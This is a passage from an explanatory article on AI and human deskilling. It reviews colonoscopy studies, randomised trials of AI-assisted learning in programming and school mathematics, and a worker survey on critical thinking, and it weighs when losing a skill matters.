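People often use the word "deskilling" for three different changes, which need different evidence and different remedies:

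| Change | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking less today | A doctor who can find growths alone looks less carefully because the AI usually marks them | Performance recovers when the doctor has a reason to look hard |
| Failing to learn | A trainee who has always had the marks never learns to find growths alone | Trainees with AI do worse on a later test than trainees without it |
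| Losing a skill once held | A doctor who used to find growths alone no longer can, even when trying hard | The doctor does worse than before on an equally difficult test without AI |

The Polish doctors had finished their training long before, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the result. But the study can't show whether they lost skill or paid less attention, because it measured what they found, not what they could have found with full effort. If the effect disappears after AI is removed, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, reduced attention is the better explanation. The experiments in which people followed a chatbot's wrong answers likewise measured how well they checked those answers at the time.

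In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, which affects decisions in the moment, from a slower change they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give their attention to something else. A doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths might put more into making sure the camera has seen the whole bowel wall. That change could be worthwhile, although the Polish study doesn't show that the doctors made it.

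### Randomised trials of learning

Researchers have better evidence on failing to learn, because they can assign learners to groups and test them within days. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

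The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the gap as 17 percent and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check what AI writes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people how the library worked. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant.

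Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or fix their code, and the different kinds of user among them averaged between 24 and 39 percent. Another 12 asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, and the groups among them averaged between 65 and 86 percent, close to or above the average for people without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The researchers had also told everyone to work as fast as they could and paid a flat fee, so nobody had much reason to study the library.

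In an early trial, 35 percent of the comparison group used AI despite being told to work without it. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of people's screens.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a larger trial in a school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15 percent of the term's curriculum. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version built to tutor, and some with only their books and notes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a site run by the business school where several of the researchers work, the tutor version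 drew on teachers' input and gave pupils hints instead of answers.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, compared with pupils who had no AI:

| Group | Practice problems solved with AI | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Pupils with the tutor version largely avoided the harm, but they did no better on the test than pupils with books and notes, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both AI groups were far ahead.

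Neither trial shows that anyone lost a skill. The programmers had never used Trio, and the pupils were practising material from that term's course. The pupils did worse without the chatbot most likely because they had learned less while using it.

AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it, and a smaller advantage remained after a week. Students with AI were also more likely to break the test's rules, but the AI group still did better when the researchers excluded those who did. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that the gains in that study were mostly among students who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer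 use it. The review also covers trials with 1,222 participants that found harm, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

These patterns fit those Shen and Tamkin found, but in each case people chose what help to ask for. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided which pupils got hints and which got a chatbot that would give answers.

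Several other studies also link AI help to weaker learning:

- *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who didn't. Right after the session, 48 percent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85 percent of the others. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since people remember less of what they didn't write.
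- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.
- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs that someone used AI in place of practice went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams.

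### What workers say about their own thinking

Few experiments follow people at work for long, so researchers have also asked workers directly. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported thinking critically in 555 (59 percent).

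People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that AI could do the task at hand. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds. People who were confident that they could do the task themselves were more likely to report critical thinking. General trust in AI had no clear link to whether people reported thinking critically, although the study is often described as being about trust in AI.

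Some people gave sensible reasons. Many said the task was trivial, such as writing a social media post. Others had no time, including a sales worker who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job.

The survey can't show that anyone's thinking got worse or that anyone lost the ability to check AI answers, because participants answered only once and their abilities weren't tested. Lee and colleagues also found that some people confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it. The survey relied on memory too, and someone who accepts an answer without noticing its errors has nothing to report. The link between confidence in AI and checking less could also run either way, since people may become confident in AI because they seldom check it. At most, the survey is evidence that people check less on some tasks.

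### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill does little harm if a tool always does the job at least as well. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators, which most people accept even though people do less arithmetic by hand as a result. In their view, the change becomes unsafe when an institution doesn't preserve the skills people need if the tool is missing, working badly or misleading them.

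How much a missing tool matters depends on how often it is missing. Suppose that a doctor's detection rate without AI falls from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, as in Poland. Suppose also that the rate with AI is 34.1 percent, a fifth above the old level. If *s* is the share of colonoscopies with AI on:

overall detection rate = *s* × 34.1% + (1 − *s*) × 22.4%

The doctor then finds adenomas more often than before if they use AI in more than about 51 percent of colonoscopies. If they use it in 90 percent, their overall detection rate is 32.9 percent, even though they have become much worse at finding adenomas without it. But if the detection rate with AI is only 25.3 percent, as measured in Poland, the doctor finds adenomas less often than before, no matter how often they use AI.

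The improvement of a fifth comes from *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026), which reports a combined analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI also cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed by 55 percent, mainly by helping them find very small ones. If Budzyń and colleagues are right about those trials, the real improvement is smaller. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

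A lost skill can also matter while the tool is working, because people need the skill to notice the tool's mistakes. A programmer who never learned how a library works may be unable to tell that the AI has used it wrongly. Lee and colleagues cite the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the exceptions but takes away the routine work that keeps them able to do so. A more reliable tool makes this worse in one respect, since people get less practice at correcting it.

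AI tools also tend to do only part of a job. In the combined analysis, AI did not significantly change how often doctors found sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also turn into cancer. A doctor who waits for the AI's marks may miss growths that the AI is poor at spotting. The detection rate in the Polish study didn't include these lesions, so it couldn't show whether this happened.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. If the AI works, doctors who practise without it on real patients will miss some adenomas they would have found with it. With the figures above, even a doctor who kept the old detection rate of 28.4 percent would find adenomas in about six fewer patients in every hundred on days without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest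 practising on simulations, which would avoid this problem.
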